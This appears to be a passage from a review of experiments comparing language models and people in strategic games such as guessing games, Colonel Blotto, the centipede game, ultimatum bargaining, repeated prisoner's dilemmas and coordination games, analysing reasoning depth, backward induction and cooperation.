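| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 3 | 2 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
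| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| o3-mini | equilibrium | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | equilibrium |
| DeepSeek-V3 | equilibrium | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | equilibrium | 2 | equilibrium | 5 | equilibrium |

The same model can appear to reason only a few steps ahead or all the way to the equilibrium, depending on a word or two in the prompt. When o3-mini is told that its opponent is human, its answer moves from 0 to about 22. If a study doesn't describe the opponent, the single depth it reports for a model therefore reflects both the model's ability to reason and its default assumption about who it is playing.

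The models' explanations sometimes supported these differences. Some included the argument that a language model trained on human text would think about one level deeper than a human, so beating it would require going a level or two deeper than humans. This is fully strategic reasoning. But when experimenters infer a model's belief about its opponent from its number alone, the belief is bound to fit the choice. Only the written explanations are an independent check, and they don't always reflect the model's actual reasoning.

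In the 11–20 game, several models chose numbers that the mixed equilibrium uses, and some named the equilibrium in their explanations, but none chose the numbers in close to the equilibrium proportions. Each model repeatedly chose the same number or few numbers, and raising the temperature from 0.25 to 0.75 made little difference. This predictability is harmless in a single game against a stranger, but it makes a model highly exploitable by an opponent who knows about it. If the model reliably asks for 17, for example, the opponent can ask for 16 and collect 36.

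### Do models guess too low against people?

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, compared five models from 2024 with the participants in published guessing-game experiments. They recreated 16 scenarios and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small Llama 3.1 8B for 50 answers in each. The prompt described the opponents, for example as first-year economics students or the audience of a game theory conference. All the models except Llama usually guessed lower than the people in the original experiments, and the researchers concluded that these models overestimate how sophisticated their opponents are. HSE University's press release about the study, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, says the models often play "too smart" and lose.

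However, a guess below the human average can still be too high to win, because the target is only a fraction of that average. The table compares the models' average guesses with a rough target, the human average multiplied by the fraction, in four scenarios with 18 players.

| Opponents and target | Human average | Number to aim for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
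|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 42.1 |
| Undergraduates, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 23.7 | 22.6 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 37.8 |

Against students, the four larger models sometimes guess too low and sometimes too high. GPT-4o is within about four points of the target in all three student scenarios. The models guess consistently too low only against the conference audience. The target in the original conference experiment was nearly 13, although the press release says numbers close to 0 typically win in that setting.

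These averages can't show how often a model would have won, because the model's answers and the people's answers both varied. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 13.4 in the first scenario with a standard deviation of 19.5, so its typical answer was probably far from its average. Still, the averages give little support to the claim that the models outsmart themselves against ordinary people.

The prompt also makes the numbers hard to interpret. It described the model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so the model was partly acting a role. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.7 in a group with high scores on a test of cognitive reflection (the habit of checking one's first answer) and 41.9 in a group with low scores. In one low-score run, it chose 35 and explained that somebody like itself goes with their first instinct. That answer imitates a careless player fairly well,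 but it is a poor choice for beating one. The prompt also didn't mention a prize, which Alekseenko and colleagues list as a limitation.

A guess that really is too low may mean that the model is bad at predicting people, or that it reasons correctly about an opponent it assumes to be fully rational. The second explanation is often right when the prompt doesn't identify the opponent. DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini and Mistral Small 3.2 all played the equilibrium in that case, but guessed higher, at level 2 or 4, when the prompt mentioned a human. A level 2 guess is about 22, close to the 24.5 that the undergraduates' average called for. In the conference scenario, however, the models did make a prediction error. The prompt described real people, and the models still expected them to play closer to the equilibrium than they did.

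The models fail more plainly in the two-player version, where 0 is dominant. Against a single economics student, their average guesses ranged from 21.3 for GPT-4o mini to 44.7 for Llama. In one run, GPT-4o correctly gave the equilibrium as 0, predicted that students would probably choose between 20 and 30, and chose 22. The forecast was sensible but irrelevant, because no guess does better than 0 whatever the opponent chooses. People make this mistake too, as only 10% of students and 37% of conference attendees chose 0 in the original experiment. In Kader and Lee's tests, however, o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, behaved almost like a fully rational player in this version.

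### How people play against models

People who play against a model also have to guess how many steps ahead it thinks. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the three-player guessing game for a prize of £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models, and the share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

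Eleven students chose 0 against the models, and six explained that a language model could reason its way to the equilibrium. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everybody could share the prize. This is an odd expectation in a game with a fixed prize, yet three of the four had passed the researchers' tests for high strategic ability.

Both groups were wrong about their opponents. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50, the average guess of a level-0 player. ChatGPT justified its number with a strategy it called the "centipede game", which is the name of a different game. The students who chose 0 won anyway. With guesses of 0, 50 and 50, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50, so winning isn't evidence that a player predicted the opponents well.

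All the students played against the models after playing against people, so some of the drop may come from having thought about the game for longer. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the relevant human game came first, the difference in averages shrank from 6 points to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rose, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but the evidence for this was weaker. The result also reflects what students expected in April 2024 of models that are now very old. People with more experience of newer models may have different expectations.

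### Models as substitutes for human subjects

Many social scientists would like to use models in place of volunteers because models are cheaper and answer immediately. A substitute has to reproduce the spread of human answers, including those that involve little thinking ahead, so a model that reasons more steps ahead than people do is as unsuitable as one that reasons fewer.

Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with the 11–20 game in a PNAS paper, *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models in that study failed to reproduce the human distribution of reasoning depth across many conditions. Alekseenko and colleagues add that the models were less sophisticated than people. Kader and Lee found the same in this game, but most studies of the guessing game find the opposite, so no single correction,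 such as telling a model to think less deeply, could make its answers humanlike in both games.

Models' tendency to repeat the same few numbers is another problem, because even a model with the right average would miss the variety of answers that researchers want to study.

A broader review, Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), covers 15 studies of models and people in strategic games. Teo finds that models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people, and proposes a single explanation. Human choices consist of the textbook solution plus a correction that reflects limited mental capacity:

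$$y_{\text{human}} = y_{\text{strategic}} + \delta, \qquad y_{\text{model}} = y_{\text{strategic}}.$$

On this view, models lack the correction δ in well-known games because they retrieve published solutions instead of working them out under human limits. Teo grants that reasoning models do compute, but says their limits come from computing budget and prompt length, so their errors should differ from human errors. Teo suggests four tests to distinguish the two kinds of error but hasn't yet run them.

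Some of the evidence in the same review counts against the theory. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray, and betrayal is a dominant strategy. A model that retrieved the textbook solution would betray, but GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Models also give away more money than people do in games where the recipient has no say, although the textbook solution is to keep everything. Fairness and cooperation look more like dispositions than retrieved solutions. The 11–20 game, which the review leaves out, is also hard for the theory to explain, because its solution was published in 2012 and models still don't reproduce it.

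Teo's review is a useful list of experiments, but it doesn't establish a general law about how models differ from people. Teo took most of the findings from abstracts and could seldom tell how large a difference was. Two of the 15 studies had no human data, and Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment measures how people behave, not how models do.

### The Colonel Blotto tournaments

In the guessing game and the 11–20 game, each player picks a single number, and a player who finds the right depth of reasoning will do well. In a Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and whoever puts more into a battlefield wins it. There are billions of possible plans, no dominant strategy and no equilibrium in fixed actions, so success depends on anticipating the kinds of plan other players will submit.

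Dagaev and colleagues ran three tournaments of this kind in autumn 2025. Each entrant played a candidate distributing up to 100 campaign trips over nine states, and the candidate who won more states won the match. Every entry played every other entry once. The first tournament had 205 valid human entries. The second had 207, plus one entry from each of several popular language models. The third had 207 human entries and 207 from 26 models.

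In this game, a player's level of reasoning naturally corresponds to the number of states it abandons. The obvious plan, level 0, is an even split, with 11 trips to eight states and 12 to the ninth. A level-1 player expects this, so it abandons one state, puts 12 or 13 trips into each of the other eight, and wins at least seven of them. A level-2 player expects that, so it abandons two states and puts more trips than the level-1 player into each of the other seven. Further steps can help until a player has abandoned four states, because the remaining five are still a majority. Abandoning a fifth would normally lose the match.

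About half of the human entries in each tournament had five strong states, and these did best. They earned between 34 and 44 more points than near-even splits, after adjusting for age, education and similar factors. Plans with six, seven or eight strong states had no statistically significant advantage over near-even splits. The best plans also sent a few trips to the weak states, enough to win one that an opponent had abandoned. The winner of the first two tournaments sent 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips to the nine states.

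The models were more predictable than the humans. In the third tournament, 27.1% of the models' entries were near-even splits, compared with 6.8% of the human ones, and only 18.8% of the models' entries had five strong states. About 43% of the models' allocations to individual states ended in the digit 1, probably because an even split of 100 trips across nine states gives each about 11. An opponent needs only 12 trips to win a state where a model sent 11.

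People took all of the top ten places in all three tournaments. In the second, this is only weak evidence that people played better, because models supplied only about a tenth of the entries. An all-human top ten would happen about a third of the time even if the models were just as good. In the third tournament, which had equal numbers of human and model entries, it would happen only about once in a thousand times if the models were just as good.

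The published scores for the third tournament imply that the average human entry earned about 238 of a possible 413 points and the average model entry about 175, but the pool of models included several small ones, down to a Llama model with one billion parameters. Entries from Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points, Grok 4's 291, GPT-5's 277 and o3's 268, all well above the human average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 178, and Llama 3.1 8B came last with 67. The tournament therefore doesn't show that a typical person plays this game better than the strongest models of 2025, although the best of the 207 people beat every model entry.

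Some of the human lead at the top may also come from variety. People differ in training, effort and luck, so their entries vary more than nine entries from the same model do. A group with a wide spread will take many of the highest and lowest places in a ranking even when its average is ordinary.

The conditions also favoured people. The entrants were volunteers, many of them recruited through the researchers' social media and YouTube promotion, and over 40% named mathematics, computing or a technical subject as their field. They could take as long as they liked before the deadline, try out plans on paper or write a program to simulate the tournament. Each model entry came from a single prompt, with no practice and no feedback. The prompt also required the nine numbers first and the explanation last, so a model that doesn't reason before it replies had to choose its numbers before writing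 anything about its opponents. The four models at the top of the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4, can all reason before they answer, which fits this explanation.

Giving a model one prompt and taking one answer tests what people get when they simply ask for a plan, as they often do, but it is a poor test of the best plan the model could produce. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) had models simulate the outcomes of play against themselves and revise their strategies step by step, much as a level-k player would. This produced stronger strategies that were harder to exploit in several resource-allocation and auction games. Dagaev and colleagues accept that other prompts, repeated sampling or feedback could change their results. A closer comparison with the human entrants would give models the same freedom, including time to build a set of likely rival plans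 and test their own against it.

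## Games with ordered moves and backward induction

In the guessing game, players can't be sure how many steps ahead the others think. When players move in turn and see every earlier move, they can use backward induction, which starts from the last move. The last player has nobody left to predict and can pick the option with the highest payoff. The player before can predict that choice and best respond to it, and the same reasoning continues back to the first move. Backward induction usually gives an exact answer, but it assumes that every later player will reason the same way, and hardly any players do in the best-known example.

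### The centipede game

Two players, A and B, take turns. On each turn, a player can take, which ends the game, or pass. Each pass doubles the money on the table, and a player who takes gets four-fifths of it.

| Turn | Who moves | A gets if the mover takes | B gets if the mover takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | A | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 8 | 32 |
| Everyone passes | | 64 | 16 |

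At turn 4, B gets 32 by taking and 16 by passing, so B takes. At turn 3, A can predict that passing would leave A with 8, so A takes and gets 16. At turn 2, B can predict that passing would leave B with 4, so B takes and gets 8. At turn 1, A can predict that passing would leave A with 2, so A takes and gets 4. The game ends at turn 1 with 4 for A and 1 for B, although passing at every turn would have given them 64 and 16.

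People rarely stop there, and they have good reason not to. Suppose A thinks B will pass at turn 2 with probability $p$. Passing then pays A 2 if B takes, and at least 16 if B passes, because A can take at turn 3. Passing beats taking when

$$2(1-p) + 16p > 4, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

The one-in-seven threshold also applies at turns 2 and 3 because the payoffs keep doubling. Turn 4 is the only turn where the better-paying choice does not depend on a prediction.

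In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) had 102 pairs of tournament chess players play a six-turn version of the centipede game for real money, with a top prize of $256. Only 3.9% of first movers took at turn 1, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did. First movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with a certain $4 for taking, so taking at turn 1 was a mistake given how the others played.

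Other motives were at work too. Of the players who reached the sixth and last turn, 37% passed, which cost them $64 and benefited only their opponent. One grandmaster explained that the other player was a friend he could trust. (An earlier experiment by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had found the opposite: 69% of chess players took at turn 1, including all 26 grandmasters. Levitt and colleagues copied that design closely and could not reproduce the result.)

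The economist Philip Reny found a deeper problem with the textbook solution. Suppose both players start by believing that they are both rational, and that rational players take at once. If A passes, B has seen A do something that the theory rules out. B no longer has reason to expect A to take at turn 3, and may sensibly pass as well. Because A can foresee this, passing at turn 1 may have been rational.

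### Race to 100

Levitt and colleagues therefore had the same chess players play a game without these complications. In Race to 100, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, because the opponent must leave it between 91 and 99. In the same way, a player who reaches 80 can always get to 90, and so on back to 10. The second player can always reach 10 first, and so can always win. Kindness and beliefs about the other player hardly matter, because the winner gets everything and the winning moves work against any opponent.

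In 57.3% of the games, a player reached 10 and made no mistakes from there. A variant also allowed players to add 10, which made the winning totals 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89. Only 12.6% of those games were solved from the first move. Chess players who seemed to be reasoning backwards in the original game may have succeeded partly by noticing that round numbers win.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. When these players moved first in the centipede game, they had ten chances to take at turn 1 and passed every time. Players who solved neither race until the very end passed about as often. Taking early in the centipede game is therefore a poor measure of the ability to reason backward, and the same caution applies to language models.

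### Recent models in these games

The evidence on models from late 2025 and 2026 is thin. There is one detailed experiment on the centipede game, and nobody seems to have published a test of Race to 100 itself.

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, ran the centipede experiment on eight models. Players A and B alternate turns, and each can take or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, and whoever takes gets three-quarters of it, so A can take 30 at turn 1, B can take 60 at turn 2, and so on up to 180 for B at turn 6. If B passes at turn 6, both players get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other. Backward induction prescribes taking at turn 1 in both versions.

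Because this pot grows more slowly, passing becomes harder to justify as the game goes on. At turn 1, a player who plans to take at their next turn earns more by passing only if the chance that the opponent then passes is above 14%. This threshold rises to 33% at turn 2, 45% at turn 3 and 54% at turn 4. At turn 5, A earns more by taking, regardless of what B would do next.

GPT-5.4 took with near certainty from turn 3 onwards but not before. This is a sensible response to an opponent who might pass, though it isn't the textbook solution. GPT-5.1, released less than six months earlier, passed at every turn of the equal-shares version, including the last two, where passing can't earn a player more than taking, whatever it believes about the other player. Most models chose similarly in both versions, whereas people had passed more when the game could end in equal shares.

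Three models, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, took at nearly every turn, as backward induction prescribes. But GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed a test of whether they understood the rules less than 23% of the time, so their play is hardly evidence of reasoning. Saponara and colleagues also switched reasoning off and read each choice from the probabilities of the first word the model would write. Their results therefore show how these models play without working through the game first, which is a severe handicap in a game that requires several steps.

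In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) let models reason at length in zero-sum games. The game most similar to Race to 100 is Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played it perfectly. GPT-5 nano did worst among the smaller models but still chose an optimal move 95.5% of the time when a mistake was possible.

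Nim has a published formula that the models might have recalled, but results from a disguised version of tic-tac-toe suggest that recall doesn't fully explain good play. Players pick numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 30 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can fill a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 30. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made optimal moves 99.1% of the time, although only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries mentioned tic-tac-toe. GPT-5 nano did worse with the disguise, and its rate of optimal moves fell from 88.0% to 78.5%.

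In Connect Four, the three strongest models lost all ten of their games against a program that evaluates moves by simulating 5,000 random continuations. They lasted only about ten moves on average. Connect Four is far too long to solve by hand from the end, so these losses don't contradict the Nim result. But they suggest that the models' ability to reason backward from the end declines quickly as games get longer.

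GPT-5.4, which was tested in both experiments, solved Nim with reasoning turned on but did not reliably take at the start of the centipede game with reasoning turned off. As with the chess players, passing early doesn't show that the model can't reason backwards. A proper comparison would test the same model on both games under the same settings.

### Offers that can be refused

In the ultimatum game, the proposer has to predict only one move. The proposer offers a share of a sum of money, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts anything above zero, so backward induction prescribes the smallest offer above zero. But people often refuse offers below a fifth of the sum, and proposers offer about 40% on average. A high offer can earn the proposer more than a low one. With 100 rupees to divide, a proposer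 who expects people to refuse 10 half the time and always accept 40 earns 45 on average by offering 10, and 60 by offering 40.

A high offer might also be simple generosity. The dictator game helps to distinguish generosity from concern about refusal, because the proposer divides the same sum of money but the responder cannot refuse. A generous proposer gives something away in both games. If the proposer gives more in the ultimatum game, the extra is a response to the risk of refusal.

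*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) made this comparison with ten models. The sums ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and each model answered 150 times in every condition. The table shows the average ultimatum offer for sums up to 20,000 rupees. People in an earlier experiment with nearly the same instructions offered 19%.

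| Model | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more when the offer could be refused? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at 200,000 rupees |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

The size of an offer is weak evidence of whether a model anticipates the reply. Sonnet 4.5 offered 37% when the other player could refuse, but gave even more in the dictator game, where the other player couldn't. DeepSeek-R1 offered only 4%, but it gave almost nothing in the dictator game. In one of its written explanations, with 20 rupees to divide, it considered offering 1, noted that people reject insulting offers, and then considered 4 or 5. Comparing the two games is meant to detect this kind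 of prediction. Newer models weren't reliably better at the test, since GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly passed and Sonnet 4.5 failed.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that half of the models don't understand the strategic side of the ultimatum game, but their prompts make that conclusion less secure. The ultimatum prompt follows the original human experiment and includes a long argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. The dictator prompt includes a shorter argument for giving little. A model that accepted the longer argument would offer the minimum even if it had thought about the responder's reply, which could explain the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Kimi K1.5. This doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5, whose offers were far above the minimum. The five models that passed did so despite being told that refusal made no sense,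 which makes their result more convincing.

The prompts also began by telling the model to answer as if it were human. Repeating this instruction at the end raised most models' offers in the ultimatum game, so some of the apparent generosity or prediction is probably imitation of human answers.

In alternating-offer bargaining, a responder who refuses an offer makes the next one, and delay makes any deal worth less. Suppose 100 rupees shrink to 60 after one refusal, and the second offer is final. The responder could refuse and then keep nearly all of the 60, so the first proposer has to offer about 60 at the start, and the responder accepts. When both sides know the rules and each other's payoffs, the theory predicts no delay.

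Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a harder version in which the buyer knows more than the seller about how well a product will sell. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba held 9,840 negotiations with one another. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with the equilibrium prediction of 1.25. The delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the maximum joint gain, depending on how heavily delay was penalized. The strongest models took slightly longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) but got better deals. They never accepted a contract that lost them money, while the weakest accepted one in 19.2% of negotiations.

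These models responded to the cost of waiting, since they bargained for longer when the prompt left it out. But a seller may also need time to find out what the buyer knows, so the extra rounds aren't clear evidence of a failure of backward induction. A version of the game without private information would be a cleaner test.

### Cooperation with a known last round

Backward induction also applies to games that players repeat a fixed number of times. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is a dominant strategy in a single round, but cooperating can earn a player more points over many rounds, because the other player can punish a defection later. If both know that round 10 is the last, nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. A defection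 in round 9 then has no effect on round 10, so both defect in round 9 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round back to the first.

Defecting in round 10 requires only recognizing that no rounds remain, not backward induction. Round 9 is the first test of backward induction, and the right choice there depends on the opponent. Suppose the opponent will cooperate in round 9, and will defect in round 10 if betrayed. A player who defects in round 9 earns 5 and then 1. A player who waits until round 10 to defect earns 3, then 5 if the opponent is still cooperating and 1 otherwise. Waiting is therefore better if the opponent is more likely than not to cooperate to the end.

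In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) paired Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B with one another and with copies of themselves. When told the game would last *at least* ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told it would last *exactly* ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and never earlier. The other four still cooperated in every round.

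GPT-5 timed its defection perfectly against those four, but not against a copy of itself. Both defected in round 10, and either would have gained 2 points by defecting a round sooner. The prompts described the opponent only as another agent, so GPT-5 had little reason to expect the copy to defect in the same round.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers many more models, with 25 playing 38 games and making 826,990 decisions in all. Across ten games about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the average cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The prompts stated the number of rounds. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in selected rounds.

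| Model | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

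The change from round 9 to round 10 is more informative than the level, because the level depends on the opponents. All of these models except GPT-5 Nano played only against simple programs, some of which defect constantly. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Its 57% in the last round therefore doesn't mean that it was wavering. It treated the last round like any other, whereas GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models stopped cooperating almost completely. (In human experiments, 10% to 20% of players typically still cooperate in the last round.)

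None of the models that defected at the end showed the unravelling that backward induction predicts. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated exactly as often in round 9 as in round 8. But waiting until round 10 to defect is often the best response, because many of the programs reward cooperation and none of them accounts for the end of the game.

The figures have other weaknesses. Affonso ran each of the strongest models only once against each program in each game, and pooled the results of ten games with different solutions. In one of them, players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much, so restraint can be in a player's own interest even in the last round. The 38 games also include the centipede game and alternating offers, but Affonso doesn't report results for individual models in either.

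GPT-5 Nano comes closest to the equilibrium, since it defects from the start. As with early taking in the centipede game, this doesn't prove that it used backward induction. A player who looked at one round at a time would also defect, because defecting is dominant in a single round. *SODE* (2026) reports similar short-sightedness in reasoning models, which often worked out the payoffs of a single round and defected when cooperation would have earned more. Emphasising the long run in the prompt made them cooperate more steadily with a generous opponent.

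To test backward induction, the prompt also has to tell the model which round is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its earlier version, which compared models' cooperation with the backward-induction solution of a 15-round game. The models had not been told that the game would end after round 15, so their cooperation rates of around 90% did not contradict that solution.

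### Failed reasoning or a disposition to cooperate

A model that cooperates in what it knows is the last round has either missed that defecting has a higher payoff or cooperated anyway. A model like Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have missed this, since it only has to notice that 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Small open models may miss it, since *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* found that they don't reason back from the final round.

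Pal and colleagues have the best evidence that the choice depends on what the model takes its goal to be. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated to the end of the ten-round games, but switched to defecting almost always when the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" was added to the prompt. The models were able to defect, but didn't treat maximising their own points as the default aim.

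The sentence didn't make the models better strategists, though. The game's length was unspecified, and in such a game constant defection does badly against anyone who returns cooperation. The models seem to have treated the sentence as an instruction to be selfish rather than a reason to work out the best strategy.

The differences between models are also evidence against failed reasoning as the explanation for cooperation. If models cooperated because they couldn't work out the game, small models should cooperate most. In Affonso's data, the smallest OpenAI model cooperates least, and Anthropic's large models cooperate more than its small ones, at about 70% versus 40%. Part of that gap comes from the opponents, because the small models also played against other language models, which defected more often than the programs did. But a gap remains when only replies to cooperation are counted,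 with Claude Haiku 4.5 returning cooperation 68.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 92.8%.

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training instilled cooperation as a value in itself, and notes that its models still wrote about fairness and mutual benefit in the last round. He also concedes that the models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to such choices. The data do not establish that training is the cause.

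"Disposition" may also suggest more stability than these models have. Saponara and colleagues gave their eight models a standard questionnaire on how much a person values other people's payoffs. The answers changed with the order of the options and didn't predict how the models played the centipede game. But when the prompt assigned a model a more generous set of answers, it generally passed more.

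Cooperating to the end can even be an equilibrium if players choose a policy for the whole game and not a separate move for each round. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses players who follow the rule "cooperate until somebody defects, then always defect" with the same probability in every round. Full cooperation over $H$ rounds is then stable when

$$(H-1)(R-P) \ge 2(T-R),$$

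where $R$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $T$ for defecting alone. With the usual payoffs of 3, 1 and 5, three rounds are enough. The theory gets this result by ruling out a defection in the last round alone. That fits Opus 4.6, which didn't change its behaviour at the end, but Gemini 3 Pro did exactly what the theory rules out.

Last-round cooperation by the strongest models looks more like a default to cooperate than a failure to reason. It is still unclear whether they can reason back any further, because the opponents in these experiments gave them little reason to defect before the last round. A better test would instruct the model to maximise its own points, and tell it that round 10 is the last and that its opponent will defect in that round whatever happens. A model that can reason one step back would then defect in round 9.

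## Coordination games

A coordination game has several equilibria, and players gain by making matching or complementary choices. Suppose two people in separate rooms each write down heads or tails, and both win a prize if they write the same word. Both writing heads is an equilibrium, and so is both writing tails. Each player's best response is to write whatever the other writes, but neither can work out from the payoffs what that will be, so even two perfect reasoners can fail to match. They need something else to guide their choices, such as earlier rounds, a convention, or a shared sense that one answer is more obvious.

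### The Battle of the Sexes

The best-known coordination game, the Battle of the Sexes, adds a conflict of interest. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses the payoffs below. The football fan picks the row and gets the first number in each cell.

| | Football | Ballet |
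|---|---|---|
| Football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both at football is an equilibrium, because changing alone would leave either player with nothing, and the same goes for both at ballet. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the football fan picks football with a probability $p$ that makes the ballet fan indifferent between the two:

$$7p = 10(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \tfrac{10}{17}.$$

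The ballet fan picks ballet with the same probability. The two players end up together only 48% of the time and average about 4 points each per round, less than the 7 a player gets by giving in.

Players who meet repeatedly can take turns. The table shows what each player earns over ten rounds.

| What the players do | Football fan | Ballet fan |
|---|---|---|
| Both take turns | 85 | 85 |
| Football fan insists, ballet fan gives in | 100 | 70 |
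| Football fan insists, ballet fan alternates | 50 | 35 |
| Both insist | 0 | 0 |

Insisting can make sense if it persuades the other player to give in. But it can gain at most 15 points over taking turns, and each missed round loses 10. Against a partner who starts out alternating, insisting scores higher only if the partner gives in after a single miss.

### GPT-4 and a partner who takes turns

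Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, so their results describe models from 2022 and 2023. The models played ten-round games against one another and against simple programs. In a game where players choose between football and ballet, one program alternated between the two, as people often do, starting with the option the model preferred. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, so it matched the program half the time and earned 50 points out of a possible 85.

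Changing the labels, the order of the options, the currency or the cover story made no difference. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs to favour the other option, GPT-4 persistently chose that option instead.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, however, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when the prompt presented the same moves as a game between two strangers. Riemer and colleagues found the same gap between predicting and acting in rock-paper-scissors.

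The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a prompt they call "social chain-of-thought", or SCoT. With this prompt, GPT-4 began alternating in round 5. The ordinary prompt had allowed only a one-token answer (a word or part of a word), so some of the improvement may have come from having any extra step before the choice. SCoT may also not help in other games. In rock-paper-scissors, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model earned less than people both with its ordinary prompt and with one labelled SCoT.

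Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4 without knowing whether their partner was human. One group played the ordinary version, and the other played the version prompted to predict its partner's move first. The second group matched their partner more often, scored higher, and were more likely to believe they had played a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not change people's scores.

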